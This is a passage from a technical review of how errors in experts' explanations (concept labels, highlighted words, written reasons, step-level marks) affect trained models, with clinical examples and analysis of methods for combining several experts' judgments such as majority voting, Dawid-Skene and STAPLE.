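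Clinical records could have the same fault if doctors choose findings to fit a diagnosis, as Norman's radiologists partly did when they were given a worrying patient history with the chest films. A model might then learn to score "bronchial wall thickening" from anything that suggests bronchiolitis.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that developers should not eliminate leakage, because lists of findings are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck discards evidence the model needs. The LIDC-IDRI ratings, for example, leave out nodule size. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to give the right label when someone has set every finding to its true value.

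The argument is convincing for evidence the named findings leave out, such as size, but information about a hospital stamp can leak through the same scores, and measuring accuracy on familiar data will not distinguish the two. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the findings.

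### When a clinician corrects a finding

A user can correct the findings that a concept bottleneck model predicts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can change the bone spur score, and the model's second stage will recalculate the grade. In a model that only predicts findings alongside the diagnosis, changing a finding would not change the diagnosis.

Park and colleagues simulated such corrections in bird classification. After training with 20% of findings flipped, correcting five randomly chosen findings raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%. Correcting the five findings the model was least certain about raised it to 71.2%, and correcting ten raised it to 82.0%. Choosing the least certain findings uses an expert's time efficiently, but after training with 40% of findings flipped, ten such corrections brought accuracy to only 10.7%.

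They also made wrong corrections on purpose. A few of these only slightly reduced the performance of models trained on the original findings, but they hurt models trained on flipped findings much more. If the clinicians who correct a model share the habits of those who supplied its training data, their mistakes could therefore do harm during both training and correction.

Leakage makes even an accurate correction risky. Suppose the score for "irregular border" reflects everything that makes a nodule look malignant. A radiologist who lowers the score because the border is smooth will also unintentionally remove evidence from the nodule's other features.

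Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a finding's score responds to the part of the image that the finding describes, but they did not test corrections. They used a concept embedding model, which represents each finding by many numbers but shows the user a single score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In a clinic, a doctor could see almost the same findings beside a different diagnosis.

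### Predicting a label and a reason code together

Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, tested a simpler design called Teaching Explainable Decisions (TED). It merges each label and its reason into a single class, such as "refuse: high debt", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict these classes. The classifier learns which reason an expert would probably give, but it does not have to use that reason to reach its decision.

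Hind and colleagues had no reasons from real experts, so they used rules to generate decisions and reasons for about 10,000 loan applications and a similar number of employees who might leave a company. Then they added two kinds of random error. One blurred the thresholds between categories, as if loan officers disagreed about how much debt is "high". The other moved some cases into a neighbouring category, as if an officer had misread "medium" as "high".

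As errors increased, the accuracy of the best classifiers fell gradually and stayed close to that of an "oracle" that knew the original rules. Other classifiers were erratic or less accurate. Both kinds of error were near misses in random directions, so the tests do not cover an officer who always enters the wrong code for a certain kind of applicant. A classifier would presumably learn that habit as easily as a correct rule.

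TED also needed few reasons. Hind and colleagues removed 90% of them and trained a second model to predict the missing ones from the application and the decision, with little loss of accuracy. A hospital might therefore do better to collect careful reasons for a tenth of its cases than hurried ones for all of them, though real clinical reasons are unlikely to follow such tidy rules.

They left open what to do when the predicted label contradicts the predicted reason. Such contradictions should be rare if one person gives the label and the reason at the same time. But if the labels come from biopsies and radiologists add reasons from the scans, some training cases may pair "malignant" with "smooth border, no growth", and the classifier can learn that combination. Hind and colleagues suggest that a model could infer the reasons from the existing labels instead. The output would then look coherent,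 but the user would lose a warning that the label or the reason may be wrong.

### Naming the feature that separates two cases

In discriminative feature feedback, a teacher gives a reason only after the model makes a mistake, and the reason compares two cases. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a medical example. The model diagnoses a new patient and cites an earlier patient with that diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that separates the two patients, such as a blood test result.

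The theory assumes that all cases fall into m groups, each with one label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. Sabato's algorithm builds a rule around an earlier case and adds a condition each time the rule gives a wrong answer. A sound rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each of the other groups. If a rule reaches m conditions, at least one of the teacher's answers used to build it must have broken the assumptions, so the algorithm deletes the rule.

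With a perfect teacher, the algorithm makes at most m rules, and each makes at most m − 1 mistakes. Suppose the teacher breaks the assumptions in k cases, by giving a wrong label, a wrong feature or both. Each of these exceptions can spoil or create one rule, which can then make m mistakes before the algorithm deletes it. So:

total mistakes ≤ m(m − 1) + mk

For 20 groups, the limit is 380 mistakes with a perfect teacher, 580 with 10 exceptions and 2,380 with 100. Exceptions are not always the teacher's fault. A patient with a rare condition, for example, may not fit any group.

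The limit does not depend on how many features the teacher could have named. It is also much better than the one in Dasgupta and Sabato's earlier paper, *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), which grew with the square of k. If every group has its own label, another of Sabato's algorithms makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average, or 1,360 for 20 groups and 100 exceptions.

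These limits cover the worst possible order of cases. If a teacher with 20 groups breaks the assumptions in 5% of cases, mk equals the total number of cases, so the first limit is uninformative. But when cases arrive at random from a stable population, Sabato proves that an algorithm's error rate can approach the exception rate, which here is 5%.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about groups. Let d be the most mistakes the best algorithm can make with a perfect teacher. A simple method runs that algorithm and restarts it whenever it makes d + 1 mistakes, since at least one answer must then have been wrong. If k answers are wrong, this method makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes.

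Bar Oz and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better for every kind of teacher. In their hardest example, the learner gets no information from the teacher's features until it has received d of them about the same earlier case. If that case has a wrong label, the learner makes d mistakes before it can find out. A learner that uses only labels eventually makes only about one extra mistake for each additional wrong label.

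Reasons can still be worth this risk, because d may be far smaller than the number of mistakes a model would make without them. In another example from the paper, one feature out of infinitely many determines the label. A learner that receives only labels can go on making mistakes forever, but one that also receives reasons stops after one mistake, because the teacher then names the deciding feature. Even if the teacher breaks the rule ten times, the learner makes at most 21 mistakes.

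## Errors in written reasons and reasoning steps

Training can use written reasons in three ways. An expert can highlight words in a report, which works like a mask on an image. She can also write an explanation that the model learns to produce, or mark each step of the model's own reasoning as right or wrong. Most of the experiments below trained models on reasons as well as answers, but software or other language models wrote most of the reasons. There is very little evidence on reasons written by clinicians.

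### Highlighted words and written rules

For highlighted words, the explanation loss works like the one that matches a saliency map to a mask. Hartmann and Sonntag describe it as the sum of the differences between the expert's mark and the model's importance score for each word.

In text, leaving one short word out of a highlight can reverse its meaning. Suppose a report reads "smooth margin, no spiculation" and is labeled "benign". A radiologist highlights "spiculation", the finding she was checking for, but not "no". The loss then trains the model to rely on "spiculation" and disregard "no", so the model may learn to associate spiculation with benign nodules.

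Even careful highlights can be incomplete. Hartmann and Sonntag cite evidence that the words people highlight do not always contain enough information to predict the label, although training on them can still help. They also cite a finding that models can benefit from highlights that allow accurate predictions from the highlighted words alone. Developers could keep only such highlights, which would remove many irrelevant ones but not highlighted shortcuts, since a shortcut predicts the label well.

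Developers can also convert a written explanation into a rule that labels new cases. In their 2022 survey, Hartmann and Sonntag call this the dominant way of learning from free text. If a radiologist writes "malignant because it is larger than 8 mm", software can apply that rule to thousands of unlabelled scans. A bad reason can then produce many wrong labels, unlike a bad outline, which affects only the scan it is drawn on.

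### What a false reason teaches a language model

The other approach is to train a language model to write the explanation itself. Such a model produces text one word at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to each word of the expert's text. When that text is a reason followed by a label, the loss has two parts:

reason loss = −log p(reason | case)

label loss = −log p(label | case, reason)

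The reason loss trains the model to write the reason from the case, and the label loss trains it to give the label from the case and the reason. Both are sums over words, so a 60-word reason contributes 60 terms and a one-word label contributes one. Unless developers weight the two losses differently, training mostly teaches the model to write the reason.

Suppose a case describes a 14 mm nodule with a spiculated edge, and a biopsy has found cancer. A hurried expert writes "The edge is smooth, which suggests cancer", and the label is "malignant". The reason loss trains the model to describe a spiculated edge as smooth, and the label loss trains it to answer "malignant" after a reason that mentions a smooth edge. The model can learn that smooth edges indicate cancer, and may then describe a later patient's harmless smooth nodule accurately but misdiagnose it. Or it can learn to ignore the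 reason and rely on the case, so its diagnoses may be right but readers can't use its explanations to check them.

Whether a model relies on written reasons or ignores them should depend on the rest of the dataset. If every reason were random, the label loss would be lowest when the model ignored them all. If most reasons are sound, relying on them lowers the loss, and the model will then also rely on the false ones it writes itself. A modest share of errors can therefore harm the answers in a way that entirely random reasons would not.

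Developers can reduce the effect of false reasons on the label by training the model to give the label before the reason. The label loss is then −log p(label | case), so a false reason can affect the label only through the weights shared between predicting labels and writing reasons.

### Right answers after wrong reasons

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested the effect of pairing false reasons with correct answers. They trained small language models to answer questions about a passage of text. For each question, software wrote a reason that stated the type of question and which facts in the passage were relevant. In the corrupted version, both statements were wrong but the answer was still right.

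Two related studies swapped reasons between problems. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasons were the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and in the corrupted version each maze came with the steps for a different maze. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did the same with computer-generated arithmetic problems. (Kambhampati worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.)

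The table shows how often the models answered correctly. The results for questions about a passage are for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Task | Trained without reasons | Correct reasons | Wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about overlapping events | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Web search questions | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Simple reading tests | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
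| Arithmetic problems with 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |

Wrong reasons made the answers little or no worse in three of the five tasks, somewhat worse on web search questions, and far worse in arithmetic. The effect can also depend on the model. On the reading tests, a similarly small Llama model scored 94.4% after training on correct reasons and 86.2% after training on wrong ones.

Training on wrong reasons usually harmed the models' own reasons more than their answers. On the questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B named the right type of question 47.1% of the time after training on correct reasons and 20.4% after training on wrong ones. In the maze and arithmetic studies, models trained on swapped reasons never wrote a valid reason. On the web search questions, however, training on wrong reasons made the models better at picking out the relevant text.

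The arithmetic results suggest that wrong reasons are harmless when the model can solve the problem without them. The model trained on swapped reasons solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Longer problems require intermediate results, which the swapped reasons did not supply. The maze results don't fit this explanation. Without reasons, the maze model solved only 10% of mazes, so it clearly needed help, yet steps from an unrelated maze helped as much as the correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the reasons matters, not their correctness. If so, it is hard to see why equally consistent swapped reasons failed on the longer arithmetic problems.

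In another maze experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the reasons in a set of 50,000 mazes, which is closer to the situation of a developer with fallible experts. A small share of swaps lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered until it matched or exceeded that of the normal model. This is consistent with models learning to rely on reasons that are usually right. Most clinical datasets presumably contain some errors among mostly sound reasons, so the results for fully swapped reasons are probably too reassuring.

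A model trained only on valid reasons can still give invalid ones. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model only on valid reasons for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on problems with 23. Of the answers it got right, 31.6% had invalid reasons. About half of these invalid reasons had no formatting or arithmetic errors and could be caught only by comparing them with the original problem. A doctor who reads a model's explanation without checking the scan could miss the same kind of error.

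Later training can also make a model's reasoning steps less valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct search steps for cave-like mazes, then trained it further with rewards based only on whether its paths were correct. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that came with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Wrong details, wrong order and wrong answers

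*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) compares the effects of errors within steps and errors in how the steps fit together. Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general language model, on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems written by another model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
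|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The collapse when every digit was random shows that this conclusion holds only up to a point. Some of the smaller differences are also uncertain. Most of the gap between correct and wrong final answers comes from AIME 2024, a 30-question test on which accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three questions.

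A larger experiment supports their finding about wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained some models only on the 22,222 solutions that reached the right answer and others only on the 25,778 that did not. On mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the original models.

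The models improved even on problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. One model's score rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions. Yu and colleagues argue that the models learned how to organise a long solution rather than memorising its facts.

Results on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, conflict with this. In *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models scored between 34% and 38% on the puzzle after training on solutions with right answers, but between 16% and 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones. On competition mathematics, however, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct solutions written by people.

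Chandra and colleagues suggest that the mathematics result arose partly because many wrong solutions contain mostly valid steps, and partly because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Supporting the second reason, training on a language model's paraphrases of the human solutions worked better than training on the originals. If this holds in medicine, a clinician's terse note could be harder to learn from than a fluent explanation with an error in it, and a developer might wrongly blame the clinician's reasoning.

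They also cite earlier work in which many isolated mistakes had little effect on language models, but logical errors that corrupted every later step had a large effect. This could explain some of the conflict, since shuffling the steps in Li's experiment also broke the logic connecting one step to the next.

Reasoning text can be bad enough to ruin training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrote a model's reasoning to make it useless for training other models. On school mathematics, a small Llama model scored 57.7% after training on the original text, 8.6% after training on the rewritten text, and 5.2% after training on answers alone.

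The mathematics experiments are only a rough guide to clinical errors. Experiments with wrong final answers tested faulty labels as well as faulty reasons. The models could also do a good deal of mathematics beforehand, so training may mostly have brought out existing skills. The mistakes varied from problem to problem, so none of the experiments tested the effect of an expert giving the same false reason every time a certain diagnosis comes up, which would be the easiest error for a model to learn.

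### Medical reasons written with hindsight

Reasons can lower a medical model's accuracy even when they are true. Su, Li and colleagues (*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, 2026) trained language models to predict from a person's health record whether they would develop dementia within five years. Another language model wrote the reasons from the record and the correct label. Models trained on labels alone had an average AUC of 0.734 across a wide range of settings, compared with 0.604 for models trained to write a reason before the answer.

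Poor reasons are an unlikely cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for medical accuracy and faithfulness to the record. Adding worked examples with the same style of reason to a model's prompt, without any training, improved its predictions. In a further experiment, Su and colleagues kept the text of the reasons and changed only their position. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Labels alone | Reason, then label | Label, then reason |
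|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Su and colleagues suggest that hindsight caused the problem. During training, the label follows a reason whose author already knew the answer, so the model can learn to infer the label from the reason. With a new patient, the model has to write the reason without knowing the answer, and its prediction then depends on that reason. A true reason may also fail to separate the sick from the healthy. "High blood pressure and an earlier stroke" can fairly explain one person's dementia and be equally true of many people who never develop it.

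Reasons that clinicians write after the biopsy result arrives will have the same weakness. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) makes this criticism of MMedBench, a collection of medical questions in six languages, whose reasons also come from authors who knew the correct answer.

Putting the label before the reason looks safer when a developer doubts the experts' reasons, although Su and colleagues did not test false reasons. The drawback is that a reason written after the answer cannot have contributed to that answer, so readers should treat it as a justification, not as a record of how the model reached its diagnosis.

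Training on good reasons can also make a model's own reasons worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's reasoning about US medical licensing questions. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when the most common of 64 answers to each question counted. But the share of Qwen3-8B's reasoning steps that contained a factual error, as judged by a third model, rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The stronger model's rate was 17.3%.

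The AI judges gave quite different error rates, so the percentages themselves are not reliable, but every judge found an increase. A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found errors in 27.4% of the steps written before training, 40.7% of those written after it, and 2.4% of those from the stronger model. This check was small, but it shows that AI judges are not the only ones who see the problem.

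Jiang and colleagues think that the model learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim. Grading answers on a multiple-choice exam checks very few of the claims in a written explanation. Errors increased most in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved in both accuracy and reasoning, perhaps because it had more basic medicine to learn.

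Keeping only the training examples that reach the right answer, as developers often do, would not have solved the problem. Even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate in its reasoning rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review, therefore recommends checking the reasoning itself before using it for training.

Reasons known to be wrong can still be useful if training treats them as wrong. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of skin diseases, built 10,308 pairs of responses, each with a preferred response and a rejected one that had a wrong diagnosis or flawed reasoning. The two were kept similar in length so that the model could not use length to tell them apart. Training then makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. If an expert preferred the wrong response, the same procedure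 would train the model away from the sound one.

### Marks on each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers train it to predict whether each step has been marked right or wrong. They then use its scores to choose between solutions or to reward another model during training. A mistake in the marks can therefore affect every solution the reward model later scores.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Marking each step is expensive even there, so developers often automate it. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. If it reaches the right answer, the step counts as right.

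The method judges a step by whether the model can reach the right answer from it, which does not always match whether the step is correct. Suppose the model finishes each solution eight times, and one success is enough to mark the step right. On a hard problem, the model might succeed only 20% of the time even after a correct step. All eight attempts would then fail with probability 0.8⁸, so the method would mark about 17% of such steps wrong. On an easier problem, the model might correct a wrong step 10% of the time. At least one attempt would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, so the method would mark about 57% of such steps right. These errors are systematic because they depend on the problem's difficulty.

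Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on marks from people, from a language model acting as judge, and from Monte Carlo estimation. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it found the first wrong step in a solution, taking false alarms into account. They also had each model choose the best of eight solutions and checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct.

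| Source of marks | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Of the three sets of marks, people's were the best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst when only final answers counted. A developer who looked only at final answers would have picked the set that was worst for finding errors. None of the three beat a simple majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time.

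The errors followed the pattern in the calculation above. On the easiest problems, the model trained on Monte Carlo marks classified 91.2% of error-free solutions as correct, close to 95.3% for the model trained on people's marks. On the hardest problems, the Monte Carlo model's figure fell to 54.4%, compared with 86.3% for the other model. The Monte Carlo model had apparently learned to classify correct steps as wrong in solutions to hard problems.

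Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the language-model judge and Monte Carlo estimation agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's marks. Agreement is a useful filter here because the two methods make different kinds of mistakes. Two clinicians with the same training might make the same mistakes, and the filter would not remove those.

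A reward model can also help correct the marks it is trained on. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) combines the original marks with the model's confidence and reports an improvement of up to 27 points in identifying correct steps over training on the noisy marks. *SCAN* (2025) also treats automatic marks as noisy and cleans them during training. Automatic repair of image masks worked poorly when many masks shared an error. The same limit probably applies here, because a model trained on a common mistake will be confident in it.

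One wrong label from an expert can lead to several more, depending on how developers treat the steps that follow it. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common convention that labels every step before the first error as right and every later step as wrong. If an expert wrongly rejects step 3 of a sound ten-step solution, eight steps get the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues instead discard the steps after the first error, which here would leave one wrong label and lose seven good steps.

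The convention suits a mathematical proof better than a diagnosis. A doctor may misjudge a nodule's edge in one step and correctly note its growth in the next, so a wrong step doesn't necessarily invalidate the later ones. Annotators should probably mark each claim in a diagnosis separately.

An overly strict expert who rejects correct steps could also lead a reward model to score brief reasons above thorough ones. Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores of the steps to get a score for the whole solution. If a reward model gives each correct step a score of 0.95, a three-step solution scores 0.86 and a ten-step one 0.60.

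### Different reasons for the same answer

Marking and imitation both become harder when several reasons are valid. Annotators often choose different evidence. In the hate-speech collection, for example, they agreed only modestly on which words to highlight. Written reasons also differ in length, wording and order, and the imitation loss penalises any departure from the expert's exact words.

Suppose that for a certain kind of malignant nodule, 60% of the experts' reasons cite a spiculated edge, 30% cite growth since the last scan, and 10% cite calcification that is not there. A well-trained language model will give the three reasons roughly those probabilities, whether or not they are true. It does not average them into a reason that nobody holds, as can happen with masks. If developers have it always write the most likely reason, it will leave out both the valid reason about growth and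 the false one about calcification. If they have it sample from the probabilities instead, it will cite the nonexistent calcification about one time in ten.

In artificial problems, software can separate valid variation from error. The checker that Puduppully and colleagues used accepts the steps of an arithmetic solution in any order, as long as each step uses only quantities that earlier steps worked out. It rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if the value happens to be right. No comparable checker exists for most clinical reasoning, which has no complete list of the facts a diagnosis should depend on.

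Developers could check clinicians' written reasons by returning them to the annotators some time later, without names, and asking whether each one holds for the case. The radiologist who wrote "calcification" would probably withdraw it after a second look at the scan. Those who cited the edge and those who cited growth would probably accept each other's reasons. A reason that its own author rejects is likely to be a mistake, and one that colleagues accept, even though they gave a different reason, is likely to be valid. This check would not catch a false belief that all the annotators share.

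## Combining the reasons of several experts

When several experts give reasons for the same case, developers usually combine those reasons into one before training. The simplest way is a majority vote, and more elaborate methods give extra weight to experts who seem reliable. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from work on labels or segmentation. Only one of the studies below compared ways of combining experts' masks for a rationale constraint on medical images.

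### When the findings contradict the label

Suppose three radiologists follow the same rule: a nodule is malignant if its margin is irregular and it has grown since the last scan. They judge one nodule as follows:

| | Irregular margin | Growth | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Malignant |
| Expert B | Yes | No | Benign |
| Expert C | No | Yes | Benign |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Benign |

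Each expert has applied the rule correctly, but a majority accepts each finding while a majority rejects the diagnosis that follows from them. The combined record describes an irregular, growing, benign nodule, a description that none of the three experts accepts. The second stage of a concept bottleneck model trained on such records would learn that irregular, growing nodules are sometimes benign.

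This can happen fairly often. Suppose both findings are present, and each expert recognises each finding 80% of the time, independently. The majority will then record both findings in 80% of such cases but call the nodule malignant in only 70%. That leaves 10% with a contradictory record, so about one in eight of the nodules correctly recorded with both findings will be labelled "benign".

Philosophers call this problem the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates it with three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges' votes have the same pattern as the radiologists' in the table.

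List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any method that accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, gives everyone equal weight, and decides each question only from the votes on that question, using the same rule for all questions. No such method can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Stricter thresholds, such as unanimity, can avoid contradictions only by leaving some questions undecided. Other theorems soon superseded this one, according to Mongin (2018), but it is enough to show that developers have to give up completeness, consistency, or at least one of the theorem's conditions.

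One option is to vote on each finding and calculate the label from the results, which would label the nodule in the table malignant. In the 80% example, this would identify 80% of the malignant nodules, compared with 70% for a vote on the label. It also produces more false alarms. If only one finding is present and each expert wrongly reports the absent one 20% of the time, calculating the label would mislabel 9% of these benign nodules as malignant, compared with 7%.

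Developers could also vote on the label and keep only the reasons of the experts who chose the winning one. In this case, they would keep B's reason (no growth) and C's (no irregular margin). Either would justify "benign", but B and C contradict each other on both findings. Written explanations could preserve both reasons, but a checklist with one entry per finding could not. Developers could instead discard contradictory cases, but they would lose many of the difficult ones.

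Radiologists rarely follow a rule this explicit, so software usually cannot detect the contradiction. If the label comes from a biopsy, the radiologists no longer vote on it, but their combined findings may still contradict it.

### Voting on words and regions

Developers also use votes to combine highlighted words. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a training method that keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a reason for that text highlighted it. A word needs two highlights if three annotators gave reasons but only one if two did, so with two annotators the "majority" includes every word that either person marked.

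*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports experiments with two other rules on a hate-speech collection. The union keeps every word that anyone highlighted, and the intersection keeps only the words that everyone highlighted. To see how the rules differ, suppose each of three annotators highlights a relevant word 70% of the time and an irrelevant word 10% of the time, independently:

| Rule | Relevant words kept | Irrelevant words kept |
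|---|---|---|
| Union | 97% | 27% |
| Majority | 78% | 3% |
| Intersection | 34% | 0.1% |

The calculation that makes majority voting look like a good compromise assumes that all three people are trying to mark the same words, which isn't true of experts who have different valid reasons. If three radiologists each outline a different genuine sign of cancer, no pixel gets two votes and the majority mask is empty. A constraint that penalises the model for using anything outside the mask would then discourage it from using any of the three signs. The union of their outlines would keep all three signs, but it would also keep a chest drain that only one reader had outlined. Faruqui and Dubey accepted that risk when they merged radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays.

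### Estimating the truth and the experts' reliability together

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. To weight them properly, developers need to know how often each is right, but for that they need the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way round this for patient records whose true answers are unknown. Their method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps. The documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version of the method, sets them out:

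1. Estimate the probability of each possible answer in each case, using the experts' answers, their estimated error rates and how common each answer is.
2. Re-estimate each expert's error rates, using those probabilities in place of the truth.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) applied the same idea to masks. STAPLE estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the true region. It describes each expert by her sensitivity, which is the share of the true region that she marks, and her specificity, which is the share of everything else that she leaves unmarked.

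Suppose one expert has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and marks a certain pixel, while two experts with values of 0.6 leave it unmarked. The first expert is nine times as likely to mark a pixel inside the region as one outside it. Each of the others leaves 40% of the pixels inside unmarked and 60% of those outside. If the pixel was equally likely to be inside or outside before anyone looked, the odds are now:

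(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

So the odds are 4 to 1 that the pixel belongs to the region, although a majority vote would leave it out. In the next step, the pixel counts as 80% inside, which lowers the estimated sensitivity of the two experts who left it unmarked. An expert who looks reliable early on therefore gains influence over the answers used to rate her.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the region covers only 2% of the image, those odds are 1 to 49 instead of even. The same three answers then give a probability of about 8%, and the pixel stays out of the region.

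The method also needs enough experts. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* uses STAPLE to merge the regions that two radiologists marked on chest X-rays into one reference standard. But two experts can produce only four combinations of answers for a pixel, and the frequencies of those combinations give only three independent figures. The full model has five unknowns: the size of the region and two numbers for each expert. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting assumptions. At least three experts are needed to have as many independent figures as unknowns, and with three there are seven of each.

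### How STAPLE behaves on whole images

In the pixel example, the best expert outvoted the other two. But on complete images, STAPLE may hardly distinguish between experts. Van Leemput and Sabuncu (2014), in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, show that with many raters, or with large areas on which everyone agrees, the method does nearly the same as counting how many raters marked each pixel, regardless of which ones, and applying one threshold.

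The test covered ten brain structures in 20 people. The raters were automatic segmentations rather than human experts, and each was made by fitting another person's labelled scan to the new one. The original version of STAPLE gave almost the same result as a simple vote threshold, with Dice scores of 0.99 to 1.00 between the two, and the threshold fell as raters were added. With five raters, two votes were enough to include a pixel. With 37 raters, the average threshold was 14% of the votes, or about six raters. STAPLE's result was therefore moving closer to the union of all the masks.

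Most of an image is background that nobody marks, which gives every rater a specificity close to 1. If the weaker experts in the earlier example had a specificity of 0.999, each would mark only one background pixel in a thousand. A "yes" from one of them would then multiply the odds by 600 (0.6 / 0.001) and a "no" by about 0.4, so a few marks can outweigh many blanks.

Leaving out areas where all raters agreed brought the average threshold closer to a majority, between 0.41 and 0.46, but the model could then fit the data about equally well with the region and the background swapped. With 15 or 37 raters, the best-fitting solution was an inverted mask in more than 20% of cases, and STAPLE avoided it only by getting stuck on a worse-fitting solution. A version that assumed raters were better than chance did not have this problem, though with five raters it still often missed the most probable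 mask.

The experiments of Ghitu and colleagues suggested that, for a rationale constraint, a mask that is too large may do less harm than one that is too small. But STAPLE's drift towards the union of the experts' masks also lets in a shortcut that only a few experts marked, so a developer who chose STAPLE to reduce the influence of careless experts could increase it instead.

### When experts share errors

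Both Dawid and Skene's method and STAPLE assume that experts err independently. Suppose a finding is present in half of all cases and expert A judges it correctly 90% of the time. Experts B and C trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. If A's errors are unrelated to theirs, A agrees with them in 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that the experts' errors are independent, so when B and C agree perfectly, it estimates that neither is ever wrong and that A is right only 66% of the time. It therefore outputs B and C's answers, which are right 70% of the time, although A's are right 90% of the time. More cases would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. The true account, in which B and C make the same errors, predicts exactly the same pattern of answers as the false one, so no statistical method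 could choose between them without outside information, such as biopsy results.

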